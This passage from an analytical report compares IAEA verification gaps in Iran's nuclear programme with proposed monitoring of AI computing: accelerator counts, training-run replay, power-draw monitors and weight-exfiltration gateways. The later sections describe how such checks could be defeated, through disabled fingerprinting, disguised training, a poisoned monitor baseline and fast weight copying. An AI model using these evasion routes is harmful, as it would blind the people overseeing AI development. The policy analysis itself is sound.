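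The number of broken centrifuges was also uncertain. An explosion at Natanz in April 2021 destroyed many centrifuges, and Iran replaced some of them from a monitored store. Albright and colleagues pointed out that the withheld data on withdrawals from this store would have shown how many Iran had lost. Without such data, a state could hide a centrifuge and report it as broken.

Suppose a new workshop declares that it started with no stock, makes 100 centrifuges a month, and has had none break. Inspectors judge from its equipment and working hours that it makes between 85 and 115 a month. They have no cameras there for 40 months, a little longer than the time from the removals in Iran to the attacks of June 2025. Then they visit every declared site and count 4,000 machines, as declared.

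| Months without cameras | Declared output | Highest possible output | Machines that could be elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 115 | 15 |
| 6 | 600 | 690 | 90 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,380 | 180 |
| 40 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 600 |

The count proves only that the workshop made at least 4,000 machines. The 600 that could be elsewhere would fill about three and a half cascades of 166 machines, the size of the newer cascades at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) thought that three or four secret cascades of advanced centrifuges would be enough to enrich diverted uranium from 60 per cent to weapon grade.

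Inspectors are uncertain about the workshop's average output. If it could make 115 machines in one month instead of 100, it could probably do so every month, so the possible surplus grows in proportion to the length of the gap and reaches 600 machines after 40 months. Random variation would matter much less. If output varied by about 15 machines a month around a true average of 100, the good and bad months would largely cancel out, and the 40-month total would typically be off by 15 × √40, or about 95 machines.

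This also helps explain why Grossi gave a deadline of a few weeks. In the example, a gap of one month leaves at most 15 machines in doubt, which is far too few for a cascade. New cameras installed after 40 months would stop the number in doubt from rising above 600, but they would not reduce it. Inspectors also could not assume that the workshop had always worked at the rate they now observed, because it might have slowed down just before they came back.

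The upper limit of 115 also assumes that inspectors know about every workshop and its equipment. In Iran, production had moved from Karaj to Isfahan and Natanz within a few months. In August 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed its seals from a machine that had once made centrifuge parts. Albright and colleagues warned in 2024 that Iran could secretly stockpile centrifuges or open workshops unknown to the IAEA. The missing record does not rule out either possibility, but it is not evidence that Iran did either.

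Inspectors might try to work out production from the raw materials used. This would be difficult for rotors, because even before February 2021 Iran was making some of them from carbon fibre that the IAEA did not continuously monitor. Purchase records could help only if they were complete.

The same problem affects heavy water. Iran had 131.4 tonnes in February 2021, and it once told the IAEA that its plant could make at most 20 tonnes a year. It could therefore have made up to 67 tonnes in 40 months. Satellite images showed when the plant was running, but not how much it produced. If Iran later presented a stock of 160 tonnes, inspectors could measure it accurately and still not know whether there was more elsewhere.

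The IAEA lost track of Iran's production and imports of uranium ore concentrate, and of deliveries to the Isfahan plant. This weakens its confidence in the rest of the accounts, because the material balance at a declared enrichment plant cannot reveal uranium that was never recorded. A secret enrichment plant would need both centrifuges and uranium, and the IAEA had lost its record of each. Iran would still have had to convert the concentrate into gas, either at another secret plant or by misusing a declared one.

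### Enriched uranium remained measurable

Iran's safeguards agreement still covered its enriched uranium, and inspectors continued to visit the three declared enrichment plants regularly. But they lost the right to daily access on request and the data from the enrichment monitor. They could therefore verify the product only after it had left the centrifuges, and they had to estimate how much was still inside the plant.

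The remaining uncertainty was small by comparison. On 22 October 2022 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 62.3 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent in gas form. Two days later inspectors verified 53 kg of such material stored under seals or cameras at Isfahan. They could also verify each plant's whole stock in an annual inventory, so an error in one quarter's estimate did not have to carry over from year to year.

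The figures also had to agree with one another. For a three-month period in 2024, Albright and colleagues took the previous stock of uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, added what Iran had produced and subtracted what it had used. They got 2,378.1 kg, and the IAEA reported 2,376.9 kg. Many of the production figures came from Iran, so this was not an independent measurement, but false figures would have had to be consistent with how the plants were operating and with the material that inspectors weighed. For centrifuges, inspectors had neither production figures nor a complete stock to compare.

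Inspectors with access to the plants could also find undeclared changes. In January 2023 the IAEA detected uranium particles at Fordow enriched to nearly 84 per cent, after Iran had changed how it ran two cascades without declaring the change.

Iran stated in a note that the IAEA circulated in 2025 that its 60 per cent enrichment and stockpile were "fully under the Agency's monitoring and verification". That was a fair description of the declared material at the time. Inspectors last visited Fordow on 10 June 2025, three days before Israeli attacks ended these checks. But they had not verified centrifuge manufacturing since February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

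### What a new baseline would need

In 2022 the IAEA set out what it would need if Iran returned to the deal. Iran would have to declare what it had made since February 2021 and hand over all related records. The agency would also need the recordings made up to 8 June 2022, and would have to confirm that they were genuine, complete and accurate before comparing them with Iran's declarations. To test whether the records were consistent, inspectors would need additional measures, including the wider access Iran had allowed under its additional protocol until 2021.

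The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) called reviewing the recordings an "enormous task". If 27 cameras had run for the whole period, they would have produced about 35 years of footage.

Records would be the main evidence for the period after the cameras came down. A workshop's purchase orders, production logs and scrap records might considerably narrow the range of possible output if they matched one another and what inspectors saw on site. But the workshop would have written most of them itself, and there would be no camera footage to check them against. The IAEA thought it could eventually establish a new baseline, but only for future monitoring. In June 2025 diplomats still expected any new agreement to give the agency this job, even though some gaps had lasted too long to fill completely (The Star's *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind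 spots* (2025)).

Iran never released the recordings. Its envoy said in April 2022 that the IAEA would get them only after the JCPOA was back in force (Tasnim's *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*), and in 2024 Iran still insisted on an end to sanctions. Inspectors had stored some of the recordings at the Tehran Research Centre and at workshops in Isfahan. The attacks of June 2025 hit buildings at both places, and by that September inspectors had not been able to check whether the recordings had survived.

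## Iran since June 2025: a uranium stockpile that cannot be verified

Until June 2025 inspectors could still measure Iran's enriched uranium, although they had lost track of the country's centrifuges. Israeli and American attacks that month ended these checks. By early December 2026 the IAEA had still not returned to the bombed sites, where Iran had kept most of the material. The agency can state to a tenth of a kilogram how much enriched uranium Iran had on 13 June 2025, but not how much there is now or where it is.

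### The stock on the day the attacks began

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) puts Iran's stock on 13 June 2025 at 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Of this, 9,040.5 kg was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, and 834.4 kg was in other forms. The hexafluoride fell into four enrichment ranges. The last two columns below are calculated at the highest enrichment in each range.

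| Enriched up to | Uranium | Uranium-235 at most | Significant quantities at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 2,391.1 kg | 48 kg | 0.6 |
| 5 per cent | 6,024.4 kg | 301 kg | 4.0 |
| 20 per cent | 184.1 kg | 37 kg | 1.5 |
| 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | 265 kg | 10.6 |

The 60 per cent material matters most, because weapon-grade uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235 and most of the enrichment work is already done. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock comes to about ten:

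440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 = 10.6

ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) cites Grossi's earlier warning that this stock could be enough for up to ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had one.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The IAEA estimated the other 8 kg, less than a fifth of a significant quantity, from Iran's declarations up to 12 June and the plants' past operating records. The uncertainty about the size of the stockpile on that date is therefore small.

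The IAEA repeated the same figures in November 2025, February 2026 and June 2026 because it had no new measurements. The total for 13 June 2025 is still as reliable as before, but since that date bombs may have scattered some of the uranium, and Iran may have moved it, converted it or enriched it further.

For the first few days, the old figure was still a fair guide to what Iran could have done, because even a prepared state needs at least a week to make weapon parts from uranium compounds. By 5 December 2026 the gap had lasted 540 days, about 18 times the IAEA's one-month timeliness goal. The figure is also no longer a firm upper limit, because Iran had six tonnes of uranium enriched to 5 per cent that it could have enriched further, and the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

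### Attacks, withdrawal and the Cairo agreement

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the IAEA, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that as the attacks began, Iran told the agency it had already taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials and would explain them in due time. Iran may therefore have moved the uranium before the attacks began, away from where inspectors had last seen it. Rauf also reports that inspectors moved to a UN compound in Tehran.

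The IAEA stopped its checks for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement (IAEA, September 2025). By the end of June it had withdrawn all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, and the Supreme National Security Council took over decisions on each request for access.

The attacks affected eight of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran had declared. Seven of the eight, including the three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, contained nuclear material, and the other was an unfinished reactor that contained none. Another 13 facilities were undamaged, and the IAEA could not tell what had happened to the last one, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

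Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power reactor on 27 and 28 August. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume safeguards everywhere else. The IAEA would continue to give advance notice of its visits to undamaged sites. Iran promised to report on the damaged sites and their material "at the earliest possible time", and the two sides would then work out how to inspect them. Rauf noted that the agreement set no deadline.

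Less than three weeks later, UN sanctions on Iran came back into force. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had triggered their return through a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal that no country could block, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* explains. In response, Iran announced it would suspend the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked Grossi for regular reports on the uranium stockpile, and Iran formally ended the agreement the same day.

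Iran never supplied the promised report, but it let inspectors into undamaged sites. By the end of February 2026 they had visited each of these at least once, except a power plant in early construction that contained no nuclear material. The visits did not cover the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of which was last known to be in tunnels at Isfahan that had also been attacked.

On 6 February the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and asked to check the uranium inside. The vehicles could have been clearing rubble, reinforcing the entrance or taking cylinders away. Iran replied that the tunnels had been attacked and that it could not apply safeguards normally.

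### The attacks of 2026 and their effect on inspections

Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February 2026, and technical discussions were due to follow in Vienna the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

These attacks did less damage to nuclear sites than those of 2025. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of an enrichment plant at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. But the attacks set inspections back further, because the agency again stopped all its checks in Iran and then lost access to most of the undamaged sites as well. Its next inspection was a routine check at Bushehr from 1 to 3 June, which Iran helped it carry out.

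In June 2026, inspectors seemed likely to return to the enrichment sites. *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the United States and Iran had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said on 24 June that inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, 2026). But by early September, no inspector had visited any Iranian nuclear facility since the June check at Bushehr.

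On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judged council action unlikely because China and Russia, which can veto it, opposed the decision. In October Grossi told the council that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

When the board met again in November, Grossi reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. On 7 December, Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reported a statement by Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, that the agency had no inspectors in the country. He expected Iranian expertise to make it possible to rebuild the damaged installations.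 Rebuilding before inspectors return could disturb the debris they need to examine.

### An enrichment plant at an unknown location

Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant on 12 June 2025. Earlier that day, the IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear material. The IAEA asked for immediate access to the plant, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started.

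The IAEA still does not know the enrichment plant's location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material, according to its confidential report of 13 November. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes that report, says diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan.

Iran's declaration is weak evidence that the plant held no uranium when the attacks began. Under the older reporting rule that Iran says it follows, a state normally has to declare a plant at least 180 days before nuclear material is due to arrive. If Iran kept to that schedule, the first uranium was not due until about 9 December 2025. Inspectors cannot assume that it did, and even if the plant was empty when the attacks began, that does not show what Iran has done there since.

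In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the plant, too, had been "subjected to" military attacks, but did not say whether it contained any uranium. The agency wanted to confirm this and offered to begin by examining the design information at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, so that nobody would have to enter a damaged site. By September Iran had provided neither the information nor the location.

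The plant matters because the attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three other enrichment plants. If it is intact, contains working centrifuges and is in the tunnels, Iran could be enriching uranium near where it last stored its 60 per cent stock. The IAEA has no evidence that all of these conditions hold and cannot check any of them.

### What the IAEA can no longer conclude

In February 2026 the IAEA reported that it could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile "at the affected facilities". In June it reported that it could not verify the size of Iran's whole uranium stockpile, because it had by then also lost access to the undamaged sites. It also could not verify Iran's centrifuge inventory, or whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and working on heavy water, as UN resolutions require.

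The IAEA's knowledge of the undamaged sites became outdated within months. In February it could still confirm that, as of late December, no reprocessing work had taken place at the Tehran Research Reactor or at a nearby laboratory that separates medical isotopes. By June it could no longer confirm this, although it had no sign that anything had changed.

The agency also draws a conclusion each year about the nuclear material each state has declared. For 2025 it could not do so for the Iranian material it had been unable to verify, as the board noted in its resolution of 10 June 2026. The board repeated its finding that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", the wording of paragraph 19 of the model agreement. The board had first made that finding about Iran on 12 June 2025, before the attacks, because of the older investigation. The unverified stockpile is an additional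 reason for the finding.

None of these statements is a finding that Iran diverted uranium. Radio Farda (2026) reported in September that the IAEA believes more than 200 kg of the highly enriched uranium survived the bombing and is in the Isfahan tunnels and at Natanz. At 60 per cent enrichment, 200 kg would be nearly five significant quantities. If that belief is correct, up to about 240 kg more could be in the same places, under rubble or somewhere else. The agency has not been able to check even the first 200 kg.

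### The dispute over access

Iran told the IAEA on 2 February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It has also argued that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. In Iran Daily's *Tehran rejects use of IAEA report as 'tool of political pressure'*, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, objected that attackers could not bomb safeguarded plants, destroy the conditions for inspecting them and then hold the result against Iran.

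The IAEA acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", and Grossi has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. But he told Iran on 3 February that it could not make cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The agency maintains that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances, but has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns, as it did in Cairo.

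France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States reject Iran's argument that inspections are physically impossible. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they cited the IAEA's assessment and told the board that no current technical or nuclear safety reason prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged plants. Inspectors who can enter a site may still be unable to reach cylinders under a collapsed tunnel, so Iran may be right about some of the material. That would be a reason to inspect in stages, but it does not explain why Iran has sent no written report.

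Iran's security argument better explains the missing report. In November 2026 Iran warned that the United States, as a board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found and might use it for further attacks. The worry has some basis. In November 2025 the board asked Grossi to include the locations of Iran's uranium in his reports, and the United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026, so a truthful report would give it the locations of potential targets.

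But the same secrecy would hide a diversion, and it gives Iran something to bargain with. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. The safeguards agreement does not allow Iran to delay verification until then. In practice, inspectors may not get access until somebody finds a way to limit who learns the locations, or the threat of attack recedes.

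### Rebuilding the inventory

The IAEA wants to start with the special report that Iran still owes. The report would have to give the location and status of the material, including the highly enriched uranium, and the condition of the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Watchdog Hasn't Been Able to Verify Iran's Stockpile*. Iran may not know all of this itself. If rubble blocks a tunnel, Iran can list the cylinders it last put there but not their current condition. Even an incomplete list would give inspectors definite claims to test, and Iran could correct it as workers cleared the debris.

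Inspectors would then need safe access. Rauf warns of unexploded bombs and of chemical and radiation hazards from scattered uranium compounds. Escaped uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form a uranium powder and hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive and poisonous gas. Before anyone could begin counting, specialists would have to clear a route, test the air, and check that damaged roofs and tunnels were stable.

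Highly enriched uranium is usually stored in small cylinders, about a metre long and 12 cm across, because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction. Rauf calculates that the 60 per cent stock could fit in as few as 16. Each would then hold nearly 28 kg of uranium, and a diverter would need two to obtain a significant quantity. The usual sampling formula would call for 11 checks, but with so few cylinders, inspectors would do better to measure them all. So few cylinders would also be easy to move, and a few trucks could have carried the whole stock.

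Inspectors could identify the cylinders using records from late May and early June 2025, which include a count of tagged cylinders sorted by quantity and enrichment. Even if a cylinder has the right tag, they would have to measure its contents. If Iran has moved the uranium into new cylinders, the tags would not help, and inspectors would have to compare totals, as well as impurities where they have earlier samples.

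| What inspectors find | What they can establish |
|---|---|
| An intact, tagged cylinder whose contents match the records | The uranium is still there |
| An untagged cylinder of 60 per cent uranium | How much there is, but not necessarily where it came from |
| A burst cylinder with uranium in the surrounding debris | It leaked, but only roughly how much |
| No cylinder where Iran says one was destroyed | Very little, unless they find traces or fragments |

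If every cylinder turned up with its contents intact, the IAEA could largely restore its knowledge of the 60 per cent stock without knowing where the cylinders had been in the meantime. It would also have to check whether Iran had enriched more uranium since. Iranian officials say the country stopped enriching because of the damage to Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. To test that claim, inspectors would also have to account for the tonnes of lower-enriched uranium and visit the plant at Isfahan.

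Rauf proposes that IAEA safeguards, security and safety teams help Iran's atomic energy organisation recover and catalogue the material, then sort it by composition and enrichment. The two sides could use the results to draw up the zones and balances needed for nuclear material accountancy. He expects this to take time and require careful phasing, and thinks doubts about the completeness of Iran's declarations might persist even then.

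### Uranium in the rubble

Sorting matters because a blast could have mixed several grades of uranium. If 10 kg of 60 per cent uranium mixed with 90 kg of 5 per cent uranium, a sample would show an average enrichment of 10.5 per cent. Inspectors could calculate the original amounts only if they also knew how much of the mixture there was. The powder would be spread unevenly through concrete, soil and broken equipment, and some of it might have blown away or gone down a drain.

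A small loss of uranium matters far more in Iran than it did at Tuwaitha in Iraq, because 10 kg of Iran's most enriched uranium contains about 6 kg of uranium-235, a quarter of a significant quantity.

Suppose Iran had 16 cylinders of 60 per cent uranium, each holding 27.5 kg. Inspectors recover 12 intact, and Iran declares that bombs burst the other four and scattered the 110 kg inside. A 1 per cent error in measuring the intact cylinders would be 3.3 kg of uranium, less than a tenth of a significant quantity. The debris is much harder to measure, and the inspectors' estimate of the uranium in it has a standard deviation of 25 kg.

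Suppose somebody had taken 41.7 kg, one significant quantity, out of the four cylinders before the attack. The debris would contain about 68 kg instead of 110 kg. If the inspectors treated a shortfall as suspicious only when it exceeded two standard deviations, or 50 kg, they would catch the diversion about 37 per cent of the time. With a limit of three standard deviations, they would catch it about 9 per cent. To catch it 90 per cent of the time with the two-standard-deviation limit, they would have to cut the standard deviation by about half, to 13 kg.

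Sifting more debris and taking more samples could establish how much uranium was lost, but not if the uranium has blown away. A burst cylinder would contain traces of uranium whether it was full or half empty when the bomb hit it. Iran could also truthfully report a large loss and be unable to prove it.

Inspectors would then have to look for the missing uranium elsewhere. To use it in a weapon, Iran would need a place to convert it to metal and probably a place to enrich it further. Either activity could leave traces. But the IAEA's right to look for undeclared sites comes mainly from the additional protocol, which Iran stopped applying in February 2021.

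## What a monitoring gap would hide in an AI data centre

Researchers have proposed monitoring AI computing under international agreements, partly on the model of nuclear safeguards. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the two fields mechanism by mechanism. No such treaty exists, so any account of what a monitoring gap would hide has to rest on proposals and a few small prototype tests.

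The proposals concentrate on computing because it is hard to conceal. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design. The largest training runs need hundreds or thousands of AI accelerators, specialised chips that work together for weeks or months and use a lot of power and cooling. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make them. But the same accelerators can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, much as the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the accelerators computed as well as where they are.

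Whether states can agree on limits to AI may depend on whether they can check each other's compliance, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides that task in two. Inspectors would confirm that operators used their accelerators as declared, and that nobody made large undeclared uses of known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. As with a spent fuel cask kept under both a seal and a camera, one layer could still provide evidence if another failed. Many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

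### Counting the accelerators

Accelerators are separate, durable machines, so their closest nuclear counterpart is the centrifuge. They are easier to count than centrifuges because manufacturers often burn a serial number into each chip. Under Shavit's proposal, a directory would record each chip's owner from the factory onwards and serve as the baseline. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips on site or have the servers shipped to a neutral place.

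Suppose monitoring fails at a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, and during the gap somebody removes 1,000 of them or replaces them with dummies. Each random check has a 1 per cent chance of finding one, so the chance that *k* checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

With 230 checks, that comes to 90 per cent. Removing fewer accelerators is harder to detect but gives the diverter less computing power. Shavit assumes that an Nvidia H100, a common accelerator at the time, can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves about half the theoretical maximum. The table shows how long the missing accelerators would take at that speed to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

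| Accelerators missing | Checks for 90 per cent detection | Time needed for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 2,300 | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 230 | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 22 | 23 days |

Newer accelerators would be faster. As with uranium cylinders, inspectors would also have to test each item as well as read its number.

Even a perfect count after a monitoring gap shows only what is in the data centre now. Somebody could remove 10,000 accelerators for 23 days, train a model on them and put them back, and every one would pass the check. A centrifuge used to enrich uranium during those days would at least contain traces of the uranium.

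The count also depends on a complete directory. Hundreds of thousands of accelerators were already in circulation when Shavit wrote, and governments might be unable to locate many of them. As with Iran's centrifuges, counting the declared machines cannot reveal undeclared ones.

### Replaying part of a training run

A workload record logs which computations a group of chips performed and when. It resembles a reactor's operating log and has the same weakness, which is that the operator writes it. Replay is one way to test the record.

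Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, thousands or millions of times, using a new batch of data each time. Each version follows from the one before, so training can restart from a snapshot saved partway through a run. The operator would save snapshots at intervals, along with the data and settings, and give the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short number computed from a file, and it is practically impossible to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. The inspector can hold the fingerprint without learning anything useful about the model.

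Later the inspector picks some stretches of the run at random. The operator loads the snapshots from the start and end of each stretch onto computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. If the files match their fingerprints, the computers repeat the training from the first snapshot and compare the result with the second. The two should agree closely but not exactly, because small rounding differences between machines accumulate.

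The operator has to hand over the fingerprints before the inspector chooses which snapshots to check. Otherwise the operator could alter those snapshots after learning the choice, a risk that *OVIG* (2026) recognises in its design for such a system. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) also proposes fixing the random seed in advance. The seed is the number from which a computer generates the random choices made in training.

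Replay has the same sampling problem as spent fuel casks, because an inspector looking for one false stretch among 100 would have to replay most of them. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reduce this problem by taking a quick partial fingerprint at every adjustment of the weights and replaying a random 1 per cent of the adjustments. They tested a working prototype on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. In their main tests with several accelerators, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The prototype was nearly certain to detect any substitution of training data large enough to corrupt a model.

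Liu and Sharma built their system to make published research more trustworthy. The practical version relies on a protected program running on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge its output, which is much riskier if the trainer is a government. Other methods take more computing time. For models with at most about 500,000 weights, *SciCheck* (2026) found that verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model again, partly because its method includes a complete reference run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates replay as needing research and development.

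### When there is nothing to replay

Suppose the inspector receives no fingerprints for 30 days. If the operator's computers kept making them and only the connection failed, the inspector may be able to collect them later, as the IAEA did with its stored data in Ukraine. If the operator kept snapshots but the computers made no fingerprints, the inspector can replay the run but has to consider whether the operator made up the record afterwards. Shavit warns that a determined cheat might use more computing power on a forgery than on the original run, and researchers have already defeated early replay methods.

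The inspector has nothing to replay if the operator never saved snapshots or later deleted them. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted file from its fingerprint. An honest operator might delete snapshots to save space, since a single snapshot of a large model can take up terabytes. An operator could also keep the files and refuse to release them, as Iran did with the IAEA's recordings. The inspector could use fingerprints to detect tampering, but not to force the operator to release the files.

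Replay also confirms only the runs that the operator declares. To catch others, Shavit proposes that software built into each accelerator should save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory at random times. The operator would then have to produce a training record that explains each one. If a hidden run uses a share *q* of the accelerators for *T* days, and each accelerator saves an average of *f* fingerprints a day, the chance that *k* random inspections find at least one from the hidden run is:

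P = 1 − (1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))^k

If a run used 1 per cent of the centre's accelerators for 30 days, and each saved a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those accelerators would hold at least one. Inspecting 242 of the centre's accelerators would then give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run. But if the software was switched off during the gap, *f* and *P* are both zero, however many accelerators the inspectors examine.

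Shavit estimated that monitoring 10 million accelerators worldwide in this way, for runs of 10²⁵ operations, would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. Ten million is probably too low now, since Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023. The number of inspections grows in proportion to the number of accelerators.

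A hidden training run in a data centre would leave far less evidence than a hidden reactor run, which would leave isotopic traces like those in Yongbyon's graphite. An accelerator's working memory is constantly overwritten, and it is erased when the power is turned off. Electricity bills might show that the data centre was busy during the gap, but not which model it was training.

The most durable evidence may be what the staff remember. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Inspectors could interview these people, as they did in Iraq, and compare their accounts with the operator's declarations. A state could limit what inspectors learn by giving a secret run to a small, loyal team, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people developers need.

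### What power readings can add

Sensors outside the accelerators could serve as a second record if the operator's logs fail. This works well at a reactor, where heat output is a good guide to plutonium production, but accelerators have no fixed ratio between energy and computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an Nvidia A100 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and found that its most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as its least intensive.

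According to one analysis, if an operator tried to fool a power meter, the meter could in the worst case fail to rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in its declared number format. The figure can exceed one because hidden work might use a simpler format that runs faster. This is a cautious upper limit, but the same analysis includes a schedule that would hide at least 0.41 times the capacity. If inspectors can rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit falls to 0.059, which at a data centre with 100,000 accelerators is still equivalent to the full output of 5,900. Rerunning the work requires the workload records, so a power meter is least useful when those records are missing.

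The pattern of the current over time is more informative than the total. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used this pattern to distinguish training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) achieved 98 per cent with nine standard chip readings, such as power and temperature, taken once a second. Their detection rate varied greatly with the disguise used, and fell to 43 per cent against one that trains only a small set of added weights.

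In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained a monitor only on declared work. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one Nvidia H200 and a small model with 168 million weights. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson compares the alarms to safeguards anomalies because they show that something undeclared ran but not that anyone broke the rules.

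The monitor depends on its baseline, the reference recordings of declared work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors who return after a gap can start measuring again at once, but if the operator has changed the accelerators or the declared work, they may need to make new reference recordings. They would have to be present during the recording to make sure that nobody is training a model at the time.

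### Copies of model weights

Model weights have no good counterpart among nuclear materials, because anyone with access can copy them like any other file. Copying leaves the original intact, so a material balance would show no loss. Shavit notes that weights can be "copied undetectably" once a training run has produced them.

The closest comparison to model weights is a weapon or centrifuge design. Inspectors in Iraq could collect documents but could not prove that no other copies existed. Stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen centrifuge design, however, because they are a finished product and the thief needs only enough computing power to run them, usually far less than it took to train them, rather than having to build machines and find uranium.

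After a gap, inspectors could use a fingerprint to confirm that a data centre still holds the model they verified earlier. They could also watch the operator delete it. Neither step would reveal whether another copy exists. Finding copies elsewhere would be difficult even with the fingerprint, because changing a single weight in a copy changes its fingerprint.

Monitoring therefore has to detect the weights as they leave. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre. Harack and colleagues call a similar arrangement a "digital perimeter". The operator would store the data, and inspectors would later ask to check randomly chosen records. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of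 finding at least one false record. Nobody has built the gateway yet, and it would work only if guards or cameras also kept people from carrying out storage drives or laying another cable.

A short monitoring gap at the gateway could hide the transfer of an entire model out of the data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Cankaya and colleagues give 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre, and at that speed the transfer would take 160 seconds. If a copy later turned up elsewhere, inspectors would know that the weights had got out, but not necessarily when, or how many other copies there were.

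## How gaps in the monitoring of AI computing would add up

A data centre's accelerators limit how many operations it can perform during a monitoring gap. But the same number of operations achieves more each year as training methods improve, and still more if the operator can start from a model it trained in an earlier gap. An inspectorate would also have to monitor many sites at once, so even rare failures would add up to a lot of unmonitored time.

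### What one site can do in a month

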